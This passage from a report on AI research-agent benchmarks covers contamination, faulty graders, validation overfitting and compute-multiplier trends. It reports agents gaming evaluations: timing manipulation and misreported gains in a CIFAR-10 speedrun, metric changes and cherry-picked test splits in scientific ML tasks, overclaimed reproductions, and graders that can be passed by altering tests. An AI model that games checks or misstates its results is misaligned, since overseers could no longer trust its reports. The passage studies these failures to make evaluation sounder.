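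S = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …)/(w₁ + w₂ + …).

In an invented paper about a new optimiser, the main claim (weight 3) is that the optimiser halves training time. A side claim (weight 1) is that the speedup also holds for larger networks.

| Claim | Leaf | Weight | Submission A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Code for the new optimiser | 2 | 1 |
| Main | Code for the standard optimiser | 1 | 1 |
| Main | Both training runs finish | 1 | 1 |
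| Main | The new one takes half the time | 1 | 0 |
| Side | Code for larger networks | 1 | 1 |
| Side | The larger runs finish | 1 | 1 |
| Side | Training time halves again | 2 | 0 |

Submission A gets 4/5 for the main claim and 2/4 for the side claim. The main claim has three times the weight of the side claim, so the total is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5)/4, or 72.5%, even though the submission didn't reproduce any of the paper's findings. The leaf for the paper's central result counts for only 3/4 × 1/5, or 15%, of the total.

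Submission B reproduces the main claim completely and ignores the side claim. It scores 75%, almost the same as A, although a researcher would learn far more from B. A third submission that contains all the right code but never runs it would still score 51%. A PaperBench score therefore measures how much of the work an agent did. To see how many findings the agent reproduced, a reader would need the separate scores for result leaves.

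A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the rubric items about writing code and doesn't run the code. Later work such as *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a subset of it to save money. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, far above its results on the full benchmark. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48, so a Code-Dev score doesn't reliably predict whether the code would produce the paper's results.

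### The judge and the experts

Grading one submission by hand took experts tens of hours, so PaperBench uses an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, at about $66 per submission. Starace and colleagues tested the judge on human-graded replications of five papers. Its F1 score was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement with the human graders and random guessing gets 0.49. F1 combines the share of rubric requirements passed by the judge that the humans also passed with the share passed by the humans that the judge also passed.

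The judge's accuracy was also 83%, so it misgraded about one leaf in six. If a judge misgraded 17% of leaves at random, a submission that deserved 20% would get about 30%, because it has many more failed leaves than passed ones to misgrade. Even a submission that deserved zero would get about 17%. Several weak agents scored under 5%, so the real judge's errors can't be spread this evenly. They must depend on the submission, and five papers are too few to show how.

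In the main 2025 experiment, the best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and o1 scored 13.2%. Most models stopped early, claiming that they had finished or couldn't continue. The agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the limit was 12 hours. When Starace and colleagues used a harness that didn't let agents stop early, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%.

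PaperBench's human baseline came from eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted to reproduce each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with full results, these attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The agent was ahead at first but barely improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. Taking the best of three attempts favours the people, who could also use AI assistants, but they still scored far below 100%.

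These scores are out of date, because much stronger models have replaced all the models that Starace and colleagues tested. In December 2025, OpenAI still listed PaperBench among its tests of AI self-improvement for GPT-5.2.

### Both jobs in one benchmark

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that includes both rerunning and rebuilding. It uses 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, sorted by what their authors had released. For each paper, the agent must reproduce one preselected number, usually from the least resource-intensive experiment that supports the main claim. The agent's result must fall within a set tolerance of that number and come from an experiment it ran itself.

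| What the paper's authors released | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best of four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 14 of 34 (41%) | 41% |
| Code and data | 9 of 33 (27%) | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 4 of 33 (12%) | 15% |

The fall from 41% to 12% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rows contain different papers. Researchers who release everything may also write clearer papers or choose simpler experiments, so missing code may not explain the whole difference.

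The 41% looks low beside CORE-Bench's near-perfect scores. One reason is that Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't afford to test Claude, GPT or Gemini models. Another is that CORE-Bench contains only code that someone had already packaged to run, a bias that *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) also criticises. People also often fail to reproduce papers outside such collections. In a 2022 challenge that Siegel and colleagues analysed, volunteers fully reproduced only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data. An earlier effort that Salunkhe and colleagues cite reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code.

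RECLAIM has no human baseline of its own, which makes some failures hard to interpret. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and got a number outside the tolerance. The cause could be a mistake by the agent, different hardware, an unlucky random seed or an error in the paper.

Other failures clearly came from the agents. In 63 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild something usually checked their version this way before using much compute. Unsuccessful attempts used only 29% of their compute allowance on average, so a lack of compute wasn't the main obstacle.

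Agents also misjudged their own success. They claimed 128 reproductions, while the LLM judge, which checked logs and saved outputs, found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the judge found 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underclaimed, reporting 19 when the judge found 27. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports that all 12 runs on four papers reached completion, but this result calls for caution because the checks were built into the agent's own workflow.

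### What the agent already has

To reproduce a paper, an agent has to read it closely, translate the text into code, and manage and debug experiments. Researchers use these skills all the time, for example when they compare a new method with older ones. Siegel and colleagues call reproduction a necessary step towards agents that do new research, which is a weaker claim than saying that success at reproduction predicts success at new research.

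An agent reproducing a paper skips much of the difficult part of research, because somebody has already found a question worth asking, thought of a method, chosen the experiments and shown that the idea works. The known result also helps with debugging. If the agent gets 71% when the paper reports 84%, something is probably wrong. A researcher testing a new idea has no published result to compare with, and has to work out whether a low score comes from a bug or a bad idea.

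Agents have done much worse at judging whether a published result was right. *PaperRepro* (2026) tested agents that rate the reproducibility of social-science papers on a four-point scale. The best agent rated 50.9% of the 112 papers correctly, and CORE-Agent rated 23.2% correctly, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

Other benchmarks give agents less help. According to *NatureBench* (2026), FIRE-Bench gives agents a high-level question from a machine-learning paper and asks them to rediscover its findings. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents got the question but not the method, the experiments or the answer. These agents ran on Opus 4.8, a later model than the one that solved CORE-Bench. They did all the engineering without human help but still failed both evaluations.

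## Leaked answers, faulty graders and reward hacking

On most benchmarks, an agent that already has the answer mainly shows that it can remember it or look it up, a problem researchers call contamination. Benchmarks that ask an agent to reproduce a paper are an exception, because the agent is supposed to know the paper's results in advance. Mistakes in the grading and cheating by the agent can also make a score wrong.

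### Contamination

The training data of an agent's model may include solutions, or the agent may find them while it works, for instance by searching the web.

SWE-bench Verified provides clear evidence of leaked answers. It has 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a problem and the project's code from before the problem was fixed, but the real fix is available online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of what three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had memorized. GPT-5 had the reference fix and up to 15 turns to get details from each model, and another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did this from a task's ID alone.

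This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. The best hint is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter not explicitly requested in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and the software version that probably introduced it.

Models also memorise machine-learning code. GPT-4o's familiarity with Kaggle competitions didn't predict its MLE-bench scores in 2024, but newer models can recall entire solutions. In July 2026, researchers tested agents on the CIFAR-10 speedrun, where the goal is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy in as little time as possible on one A100 GPU. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had memorised an earlier record-setting program, and Claude Fable 5 had memorised a newer, faster one. If all three had started from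 slow code, Fable could have won by recalling the faster program. The researchers instead started agents from the best known program, so that only an improvement on it counted. This method works for optimisation tasks but not for questions with one right answer.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied leaks through web search on six sets of medical questions. The study looked for search results that point to a copy of the benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. An LLM judge identified the last kind. On a set that people had also checked, the judge caught 83.3% of the real leaks and raised no false alarms.

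Agents clearly benefited only from pages that contained the answer. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, an agent called Tongyi Deep Research found pages with the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got about 95% of those questions right and about 85% of the rest. If the leaked questions were as hard as the others, the leaks raised its overall score by only about 2.4 points, because it would have answered most of them correctly anyway. On another set of 100 questions, Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

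Wang and colleagues estimate the score inflation at up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. Leaked answers probably can't explain that much, because Tongyi found explicit answers to only three of the questions, which could add at most two points. The 4% seems to be the difference between Tongyi's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no suspicious site came up, and those questions may have been harder.

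The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that coding agents could find solutions in all four of the agentic benchmarks it used, either through web search or because the task files still contained the project's later history. The developers removed the history and found no significant cheating when a judge model and people checked the runs.

Restricting an agent to reliable sources helps prevent leaks only if the benchmark wasn't built from those sources. Valyu, a commercial agent that seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, found no leaked answers to the same 100 questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, Valyu's leak rate was 78%.

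Leaks through training are harder to prevent. Designers can put their files behind a password or add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that AI companies can use to recognise the files and exclude them from training data. The canary works only if companies filter for it. New tasks are safer at first, but Wang and colleagues found leaks even for recently released benchmarks.

OpenAI recommends more private tasks, such as those in GDPval, which professionals write and trained reviewers grade. Such tasks are expensive, and outsiders can't check them. That is a serious drawback, because even popular public benchmarks have turned out to contain many broken tests.

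### Tests that reject correct work

The tests in SWE-bench come from the original projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular fix, so a different fix can be just as good and still fail. OpenAI tried to remove such cases in 2024, when engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six engineers examined each task, and at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. One task, for example, required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description didn't ask for. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

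The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Impossible tasks are bound to be common among those. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362. If all 82 were impossible, the highest score without help from leaks would be 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

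OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro, and in July 2026 it retracted that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of those to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The 445 tasks that the filter passed didn't get the same scrutiny, so some of them may be broken too.

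Some of these faults raise scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers chose most often was weak tests, which let incomplete work pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and only those would score 70%, but the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. The model with that rate must then have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through weak tests, good guesses about what the tests required, or memory.

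### Valid tasks and valid checks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a benchmark can go wrong, which are invalid tasks and invalid outcome checks. A task is valid if the agents that can solve it are exactly those with the ability it is meant to test. An outcome check is valid if passing it means the agent solved the task.

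In the invented classifier task, if the designers left the test labels on the agent's computer, the task would be invalid, because an agent could score 100% without knowing how to train anything. The check would be invalid if the grading script matched the predictions to the wrong photographs, because a good classifier could then fail.

Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these two conditions into specific questions, such as whether the agent is isolated from the answers and whether the tests cover unusual inputs. A third part covers how designers report results. Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including MLE-bench, and found problems with the tasks in seven, with the grading in seven and with the reporting in all ten. The table shows some of the errors.

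| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the deliberately impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can alter the tests | 100% possible without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Lenient text matching and an unreliable LLM judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
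| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

The first two figures show what an agent could get without doing the work, so published scores weren't necessarily that far off. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining programs that an AI system had written, and the OSWorld figure comes from running a leading open-source agent, so these two are better evidence about real results.

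Designers can catch many faults before release by running a reference solution, which should pass, and by examining odd results. If good agents keep failing a task that should be easy, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard tasks, those tasks may contain a shortcut. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Zhu, Jin and colleagues found a check that accepted signs of an attack without confirming that the attack had worked, which had inflated performance by 32.5 points.

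The checklist also asks designers to publish their tasks and evaluation software while guarding against contamination. It's hard to do both well.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score by a route the designers didn't intend. The reported rate depends partly on what an audit counts. *OWE-Bench* (2026) counts an attempt only if the agent acts on it and its commands show the purpose, but it includes attempts that the agent later undoes. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), an LLM judge helped give each of 1,300 runs a suspicion score from 0 to 1. An agent that only probes the grader gets about 0.3, and one that submits work with a deliberate bypass gets at least 0.85. An agent that probed the grader and then did honest work might therefore look suspicious in *SWE-Marathon* but not be counted in *OWE-Bench*.

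The CIFAR-10 speedrun shows how much hacking can distort a result. Each model had five runs of up to 100 million tokens, with no internet access. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the 1.98-second record, so the researchers restarted them from an older program. Fable beat the record by 22%, according to the timing software. After an audit removed the hacks, 200 new measurements of its best program showed a 7.6% improvement, to 1.83 seconds. This gain came largely from training on shrunken images first, a technique well known elsewhere but new to this speedrun.

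All three models tried to manipulate the timing, Fable most often and most inventively. It moved some work outside the timed part of the program and repeated runs to try to get a faster machine. In its best run, these two methods would have made the improvement look like 12.7%.

Fable often turned to such methods after it had declared its work complete and an automatic message told it to keep improving. The harness may be part of the cause, since it kept sending these messages after Fable had run out of legitimate ideas. In its notes, Fable called its real speedups "genuine", but its reports did not reliably show where its gains came from. In one final summary, it took credit for features that were already in the starting program.

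Reward hacking also occurred in scientific machine learning. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave agents the original code and data from published benchmarks and asked them to improve on the results. They found severe gaming in five of the 12 pilot tasks. Some agents reported results on a favourable part of the test set, and others changed the metric. Some cases may have been accidental, because published code often leaves the metric or the data split unclear.

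In the main experiment, the test data was kept away from the working agent, a second agent computed the score, and a third inspected the run. No run on the 25 tasks was flagged. Different models audited half of the runs again and reached the same verdicts, and auditors from all three model families caught every known case of hacking from the pilot. This is fairly good evidence that separating the agent from the test prevents these kinds of hacking, although all the auditors could miss a new kind.

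Asking agents not to cheat works much less well. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of three machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, the instruction lowered the hacking rate by only 6.2 points on average, and the mean rate stayed above 50%. Ordinary tasks aren't designed to tempt agents, so hacking rates on them may be much lower.

### The best of many noisy runs

An agent can get a misleading score without breaking any rules. Luck could have made the best of GPT-5.5's 650 speedrun variants look faster than it was, and it can also inflate scores on validation data. Suppose an agent trains 100 classifiers, each of which would be right on exactly 80% of all possible photographs, and tests them on 1,000 validation photographs. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about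 2.5 standard errors above average, or roughly 83.2%. The agent seems to have gained 3.2 points, but the same classifier will score about 80% on new photographs.

With 10,000 validation photographs, the apparent gain would be only about one point. It would also be smaller if the classifiers tended to make the same mistakes.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) reports a similar case, in which researchers had a coding agent look for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on only 32 of them. The agent used the results of six models to improve its method. Over 34 candidate methods, the prediction error on those six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model that the agent never saw rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

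Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a company's benchmark published in September 2026, tracks both kinds of score. It has 29 machine-learning research tasks, and agents get 24 hours for each. They can submit as often as they like and see a validation score each time, but never the hidden test score. If V is an agent's average result on validation and T its average on the hidden test, the relative gap is

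(V − T)/max(|V|, |T|).

An agent with V = 0.60 and T = 0.54 has a gap of 10%. Bespoke Labs warns that a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, since the hidden data could be harder. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 had to make a language model generate text faster on ordinary processors. At one point it found a solution with a better validation score but a lower hidden score. Models that submitted more often didn't do better overall. The correlation between number of submissions and hidden score was −0.26, which is too weak to mean much with so few models.

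Overfitting isn't inevitable, though. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran Claude agents on eight datasets, for up to several hundred attempts each. When the agents saw only their validation scores, their results on held-out data improved along with those scores. The researchers then gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. The datasets in the first experiment had at least 5,000 validation examples, while the agent in *cua-speedrun* had six models, so it's not surprising that luck mattered much more in *cua-speedrun*.

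Bertran and colleagues also tested a remedy. Instead of a score, the agent learns only whether each attempt beat its previous best. Its final model can then depend on the validation data only through a series of yes-or-no answers. If N different series are possible and there are n validation examples, the true accuracy will be within

√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

of the validation accuracy, except with probability δ. With 50 attempts and seven improvements, the first of which is automatic, there are about 14 million possible series. For 5,000 examples and a δ of 0.05/7, which allows for checking all seven improvements, the margin is 4.7 points. The agents did at least as well on held-out data with this feedback as with full scores, on all eight datasets.

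When the final score comes from hidden data, as in MLE-bench, a lucky validation result can lead the agent to submit the wrong model and lower its score. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) made repeated independent attempts at MLE-bench competitions and submitted the one with the best validation score. On average, that attempt finished 6.8 percentile points below the one that did best on the hidden test. In a single long session, the shortfall was 1.9 points. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the best attempt on the hidden test was probably a bit lucky too.

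### Errors in both directions

Leaked answers and reward hacking raise scores, and overly strict tests lower them. Even when these errors partly cancel, the trend across models may be unreliable. Suppose one model can really solve 60 of 100 tasks and its successor 80, but 20 of the tasks have tests that reject every ordinary solution. If those tasks are no harder than the rest, the models will score 48 and 64. If the successor has also memorised the exact fixes for ten of the broken tasks, it will score 74, and the measured gain will be 26 points instead of the real 20.

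These errors can change from one model to the next, which makes them a bigger problem for forecasters than a constant error would be. A newer model may have seen more solutions in training, and in the speedrun the model that made the most real progress also hacked the most.

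## Tests of research judgement and invention

Even when the grader works and no agent cheats, a score on a speedrun or a Kaggle task depends both on writing code that runs and on judging which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. An agent that debugs fast can try fifty weak ideas in the time a slower one tries five good ones, and the two may well get similar scores. *InnovatorBench*, which tested 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, gave an early sign that agents can be better at coding than at research judgement. The models showed promise on tasks that were mostly coding, but over long runs they were impatient, managed resources badly and relied on template-like reasoning.

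Researchers often call the second ability research taste. *TastyBench* describes a tactical part of it, which covers designing experiments that tell hypotheses apart and interpreting ambiguous results. A researcher with good taste learns more from the same GPU time by picking the right experiments. Taste also includes choosing a problem worth solving, which is much harder to test.

### One coding agent for everyone

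*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the tactical part by having a separate agent do the coding. The tested model describes an experiment in words, and the coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code) writes the program, runs it and reports the numbers. The tested model reads the report and describes the next experiment without ever seeing the code.

The eight tasks are private, but Jaffe and Sherburn published another task that they wrote but didn't use. The tested model must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is how well the small model predicts good-quality text, averaged over the languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, but both languages count equally in the score.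 If every language gets an equal share, the Zulu text has to repeat more than four times. The tested model has to find out whether that much repetition hurts, how much spam to filter out, and whether some languages should get a bigger share, and it can't test every combination.

The arrangement works only if the coding agent contributes no ideas of its own. It must implement the description exactly and give up if something important is missing. One monitoring model rejects descriptions that contain code or are too vague to carry out. Another rejects reports that include advice or leak the hidden test score. The tested model sees a validation score for each submission, and its final result comes from the hidden test data.

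Each run ends after 40 hours of computation on one H100 or 120 hours of wall-clock time, whichever comes first. Only one experiment can run at a time. Reasoning uses no GPU time, so only the wall-clock limit applies to it.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field, then worked with the same coding agent and budgets as the models. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt is the human baseline.

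The baseline favours people a little because it compares their best attempt at each task with a model's average over six runs. But the experts were less used to writing instructions for a coding agent. The monitor rejected 5.6 proposals in a typical baseline run and 0.5 in a typical run by Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the rejected human proposals were too vague. Rejections used no GPU time, so they probably didn't put the experts at much of a disadvantage.

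### The compute multiplier

The main result is a ratio called the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = (GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score) / (GPU-hours the model needs to reach it).

Two runs rarely finish on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. They count the run that finished lower as taking its whole budget, and the other as taking only the hours it needed to reach that score. The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's. Suppose both have a budget of 40 hours. If the model first reaches the expert's final score after 17.4 hours, the multiplier is 40/17.4, or 2.3. If the model instead finishes on a score that the expert passed after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

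The overall score is the geometric mean of scores across runs and tasks, so a model that is twice as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another gets 1.

This direct comparison doesn't work for models far above or below the expert's level. Once a model passes the expert's best score, finishing even higher doesn't raise its multiplier, and every model that finishes below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5 as extra reference points. They compare Opus 5.5 with the best runs of Opus 5, then convert the result into human units using models that overlap with both references. The 17.4 hours above illustrate a multiplier of 2.3 and didn't come from any single run.

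The table shows some of the results. The last column is the final score after the full budget, on a scale where a deliberately weak submission scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
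| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval is above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs between tasks by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task, so their results come from seven. Jaffe and Sherburn say they trust the trend more than any one model's multiplier.

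The models were also far cheaper. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123, including salary. On the four tasks with plots of score against cost, Opus 5.5 did better than people for less money throughout, so METR's expenditure horizon would be undefined. On the NanoGPT speedrun, the horizon of Opus 4.8 was only $3,300. Opus 5.5 is a stronger model, but the difference probably also reflects the starting points, because TasteVal's tasks are new and still offer plenty of easier improvements.

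### Two trends from the same runs

The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months from 2023 until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores from the same runs doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear break in the trend.

The reason is that progress slows down during a run. GPT-5.2 finished with an average score of 0.70 and a multiplier of 0.28, which means the expert needed about 11 of the 40 hours to match it. Taken at face value, these figures mean the expert spent the other 29 hours gaining the last 0.30, though this is rough because the paper averages the two measures differently. When later points take this long to gain, a model that finishes slightly higher has matched many more hours of the expert's work.

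From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, released about nine months apart, the final score rose by a factor of 1.6 and the compute multiplier by a factor of 8.2. These increases are equivalent to one doubling about every 13 months for the final score and every three months for the compute multiplier. Both rates are close to the fitted trends.

The same flattening could create part of the apparent break. Suppose models' final scores double at a steady pace, from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1, and the expert needs four times as much compute for every extra 0.25. The compute multiplier then grows 4-fold during the first doubling and 16-fold during the second, so it doubles twice as fast in the second period even though the scores still double at the same pace. The measured doubling time fell by more than half, from 14.0 months to 3.0, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

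The statistical evidence for a break in the compute multiplier looks strong. Two straight lines on a logarithmic scale explain 96% of the variation, compared with 82% for one line, and the break still appeared after most of the changes Jaffe and Sherburn made to the analysis. Its date is less certain. When they resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in 48% of cases and usually on a nearby release in the rest. For final scores, the most likely break was on the same date but wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). With so few tasks, a modest acceleration in final scores could easily go undetected.

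Which trend to use depends on what holds research back. If a company is short of GPU time for experiments, an agent that needs half as much helps about as much as a machine that runs twice as fast, so the compute multiplier is the natural measure. Jaffe and Sherburn use this multiplier in two forecasting models, where it doubles with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. But if everyone's progress stalls after the obvious improvements, reaching that point sooner helps much less, and the final score is more informative.

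### Taste or skill at raising a score

The blog post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which accompanied the shadow evaluations, objects that benchmarks of AI research are "limited to narrow, verifiable tasks". The post came out before TasteVal, but the objection clearly applies to it, because each TasteVal task has a metric, validation data that resembles the test data, and scoring that usually takes under ten minutes.

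Jaffe and Sherburn concede that progress on their tasks has come mainly from better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods, and that it may slow if further gains require new ideas. They also tried to measure how much the models depend on having a score. For four tasks, they hid the metric, validation data and all validation scores, and told the models only that someone would compute a score at the end.

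The compute multiplier roughly halved, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, though with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts' baseline still came from the ordinary version. People would presumably also do worse without a score, so the models' standing relative to people may not have fallen by half.

Without a score, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the hidden scores poorly. Deciding how to measure progress is part of what makes research open-ended, and Opus 5 seems to have been better at it, but the task still told both models what they were trying to improve.

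It is also unclear whether a high multiplier reflects judgement or knowledge. A model that remembers which training recipes usually work will start well and need few experiments. The ranking of the models after five GPU-hours was almost the same as after 40, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This is consistent with much of a model's advantage coming from what it knows at the start, but doesn't prove it, because a model with good judgement would also choose better first experiments. Newer models are also more likely to improve late in a run. Fable 5.1's result improved after 30 GPU-hours in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

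People were still better at some parts of the job. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, strong models did repeat borderline tests, possibly because a record there required eight runs with different seeds.

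Thinking more between experiments may help. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5 in a harness that didn't let it wait idly for results until it had produced 200,000 tokens. The model began writing down numerical predictions before experiments and which results would make it stop them. It was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as before on six tasks, but the 95% interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

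Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.84 when it only directed the coding agent and 0.80 when it also did the coding itself. The uncertainty is large, but coding doesn't seem to have limited Opus 4.8 on these tasks. For models at that level, an ordinary benchmark with the same tasks might give similar results. Separating direction from coding is more useful for older models, which would otherwise have failed because they couldn't write the code.

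### How often agents invent something

Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe with adjusted settings, a "composed" one combines published components, and a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one component. An "invented" one has a component that doesn't exist in the literature. Claude Fable 5 labelled the submissions and could search the web for earlier work.

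None of the 540 submissions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the best runs. Runs with higher multipliers had more composed and modified submissions, and modified ones were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with other tasks. An LLM sorted 252 agent solutions into eight categories, and after people reviewed the labels, only three solutions (1.2%) still counted as novel. When agents departed from standard techniques, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the evaluation than to find a new method that held up.

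The experts in TasteVal didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Combining known methods is probably sensible when one has 40 GPU-hours to spend on an unfamiliar problem. On the NanoGPT speedrun, inventions became common only once contributors had few techniques left to borrow. Nobody in TasteVal worked on a task for long enough to reach that stage, so the benchmark can't show whether models would invent less than people once invention became necessary.

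Epoch AI's InnovationEval, from October 2026, is a more direct test. Agents get 3,000 GPU-hours to find an advance that people had already made but the agents hadn't seen. According to press reports, the agents recovered at most about 35% of the human gain. For example, if the human advance had cut a model's error rate from 20% to 10%, an agent that recovered 35% of the gain would have cut it to 16.5%.

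Opus 5.5's score of 35% or less on InnovationEval is compatible with its beating experts in TasteVal, because the two benchmarks use very different human baselines. TasteVal compares the model with the best of a few people who each had about a week, while InnovationEval compares it with an advance that is known to have worked. The many researchers who looked for an advance and found none don't lower InnovationEval's human score. A TasteVal expert might also recover only a small part of such an advance, so Opus 5.5 could easily outperform that expert and still get 35% or less.

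The results would conflict if the compute multiplier applied to every kind of research. An agent with a multiplier of 2.3 and 3,000 GPU-hours should then do as well as an expert with 6,900. Testing that would require giving experts the same problems and 6,900 GPU-hours, which would be extremely expensive. Results also depend on which advance is chosen. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, the best agent closed 82% of the gap to the human record, but a better optimiser for a small language model may be easier to find than whatever produced the gains in InnovationEval.

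### Choosing between research proposals

None of these experiments tests whether a model can tell a good research idea from a poor one before anybody has tried it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one in each pair experienced researchers had preferred.

The study began with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that could have motivated each one, then wrote new proposals in answer to those questions and some extra ones. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in two separate pairs and revised their scores.

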